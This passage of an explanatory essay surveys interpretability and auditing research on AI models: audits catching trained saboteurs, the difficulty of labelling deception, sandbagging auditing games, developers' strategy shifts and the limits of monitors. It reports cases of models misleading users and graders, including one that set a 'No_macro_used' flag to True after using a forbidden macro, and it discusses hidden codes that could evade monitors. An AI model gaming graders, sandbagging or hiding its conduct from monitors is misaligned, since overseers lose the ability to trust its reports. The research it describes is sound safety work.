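Auditors have done much better against models that make no attempt to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses before a release. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the researchers conclude only that the audit would detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

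### The missing answer key

In an auditing game, the person who planted the secret can check the auditor's answer, but a detector for ordinary models has to be checked another way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind want to detect strategic deception, ideally without relying on a model's behaviour. Testing such a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), they argue that researchers don't yet have these examples, and they identify several obstacles to collecting them.

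A false statement from a model might be a mistake, part of a role the user asked it to play, or an attempt to mislead. The words can be the same in all three cases, so labelling the statement requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

In one case from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions referred to deception at the point where the model wrote its answer, but not before. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and had relied more on that result than on the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not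 planned to deceive anyone. The user still got a correct answer but a misleading impression of where it came from, so it isn't obvious how to label the transcript.

Mistaken labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose labellers marked ten honest mistakes as deception in a test set of 100 transcripts. A detector that recognised real deception perfectly would score 90%, while one that only recognised false statements could score 100%.

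Model organisms are one way around the problem of not knowing the right answer, because researchers choose the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues consider the proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

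Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it, and a monitor reading their chains of thought would have found nothing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might write down its plan, which could make it easier to catch. It might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the models in the game could not do, and this could make it harder to catch. The success rates from these games are therefore neither a best case nor a worst case for audits of ordinary models.

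### What the developers are aiming for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the most specific target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan and cited the auditing game as a sign of progress. Detecting most problems is a more modest aim than certifying that a model has none, but a win rate of 12–15% on one deliberately misaligned model is still far short of it.

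In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that ambitious reverse-engineering was no longer its main focus. Under its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, the team works directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, chooses those that suit its skills, and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the influences on his thinking. Such research can change how a model behaves in a test without explaining the rest of the network.

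Nanda now expects less of interpretability than he once did. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking.

Anthropic described a similar change a year after DeepMind. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving practical.

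Besides the growth of silent reasoning, Lindsey cites incidents that Claude and other AI systems have caused, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to these incidents, which often means finding out what the model was representing internally when it acted.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, includes a case in which the model used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True". Nothing in its written output explained this. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and regarded the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

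Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that misses a great deal can still be useful as a secondary defence if it catches some things that other methods don't, but its failure to flag anything would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The team also continues more basic research into how models think and how they generalise from their training.

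OpenAI has tried to train networks that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in Python code. The circuits that remained were often small enough to follow step by step. The researchers tested them by ablating the rest of the network, which is a much stricter check than finding a few features that affect the answer.

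A sparse model is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. Gao and colleagues had not scaled sparse models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and commercial models are thousands of times larger. They also had preliminary results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. OpenAI has since shown interest in the opposite view, that ordinary networks are already fairly easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was especially interested in Cammarata's work.

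### The case for full understanding

The main argument for continuing the more ambitious research is that nothing else could give a guarantee. A forum comment titled *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI honestly reports its beliefs. The writer can't see how pragmatic work would deliver this, and suspects that it only makes existing safety strategies somewhat more effective. A tool that finds more hidden behaviours lowers the risk but can't show that none remain, which would take a guarantee of this kind.

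In a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement, one reader argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics, especially before he had worked it out. Researchers who choose only projects with a clear use in the next few years may never attempt the work that would eventually matter most.

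*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they beat black-box methods, which don't take the same resources to build. Pragmatic researchers continue work that wins this comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. *AuditBench* illustrates the concern. A developer who looked only at the success rates would choose the helper model and drop the SAE, which would be sensible for finding behaviours like those in the benchmark but would not bring a guarantee any closer.

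None of this shows that full understanding is achievable. Even for transformers with a single attention head, the shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues gave much weaker guarantees. Pragmatic researchers can also argue that a safety measure available this year is worth more than a guarantee that may never arrive. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position, crediting the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against real behaviour and data but holding that both sides miss something. The two approaches also overlap in practice. Gao, who led OpenAI's research on sparse models, is among the best-known advocates of the ambitious approach, and his group tests its circuits by experiment.

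### Problems that remain open

Researchers at these companies describe many of the same obstacles, whichever strategy they prefer. Incomplete coverage is the most serious obstacle to showing that something is absent from a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs miss rare concepts and concepts that a model has pieced together from many separate documents. Their own NLAs may miss other things, because the activations might contain information that the model can't put into words. They give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't state, even though mechanistic methods could detect it. They don't know how often this happens. Their audits succeeded anyway, but the audited models evidently could put the relevant facts into words.

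Tools may also be unfaithful, meaning that they describe the model inaccurately. An NLA's verbalizer could infer something that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activation that prompted it. Activation oracles have a similar weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions to their own oracles, the scores changed by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names.

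A related danger is that the two halves of an NLA might develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers still expect that enough further training would produce such a code.

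The more informative tools require a lot of computation, which limits their use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. SAEs and probes take much less computation to run, and could plausibly be used to monitor a whole training run. For sparse models, the obstacle is building one large enough to be useful.

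Auditors also have limited time. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 160 person-hours on five models and mostly reached the wrong conclusions. AI agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, but Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their SAE and activation oracle in several stages before an agent could use it.

More computing power would not solve the problem of ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check their measure of evaluation awareness directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Even a benchmark with planted answers has this problem to some degree. Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues trained it, so an agent could find a real fault in one of their models and get no credit because they hadn't planted it.
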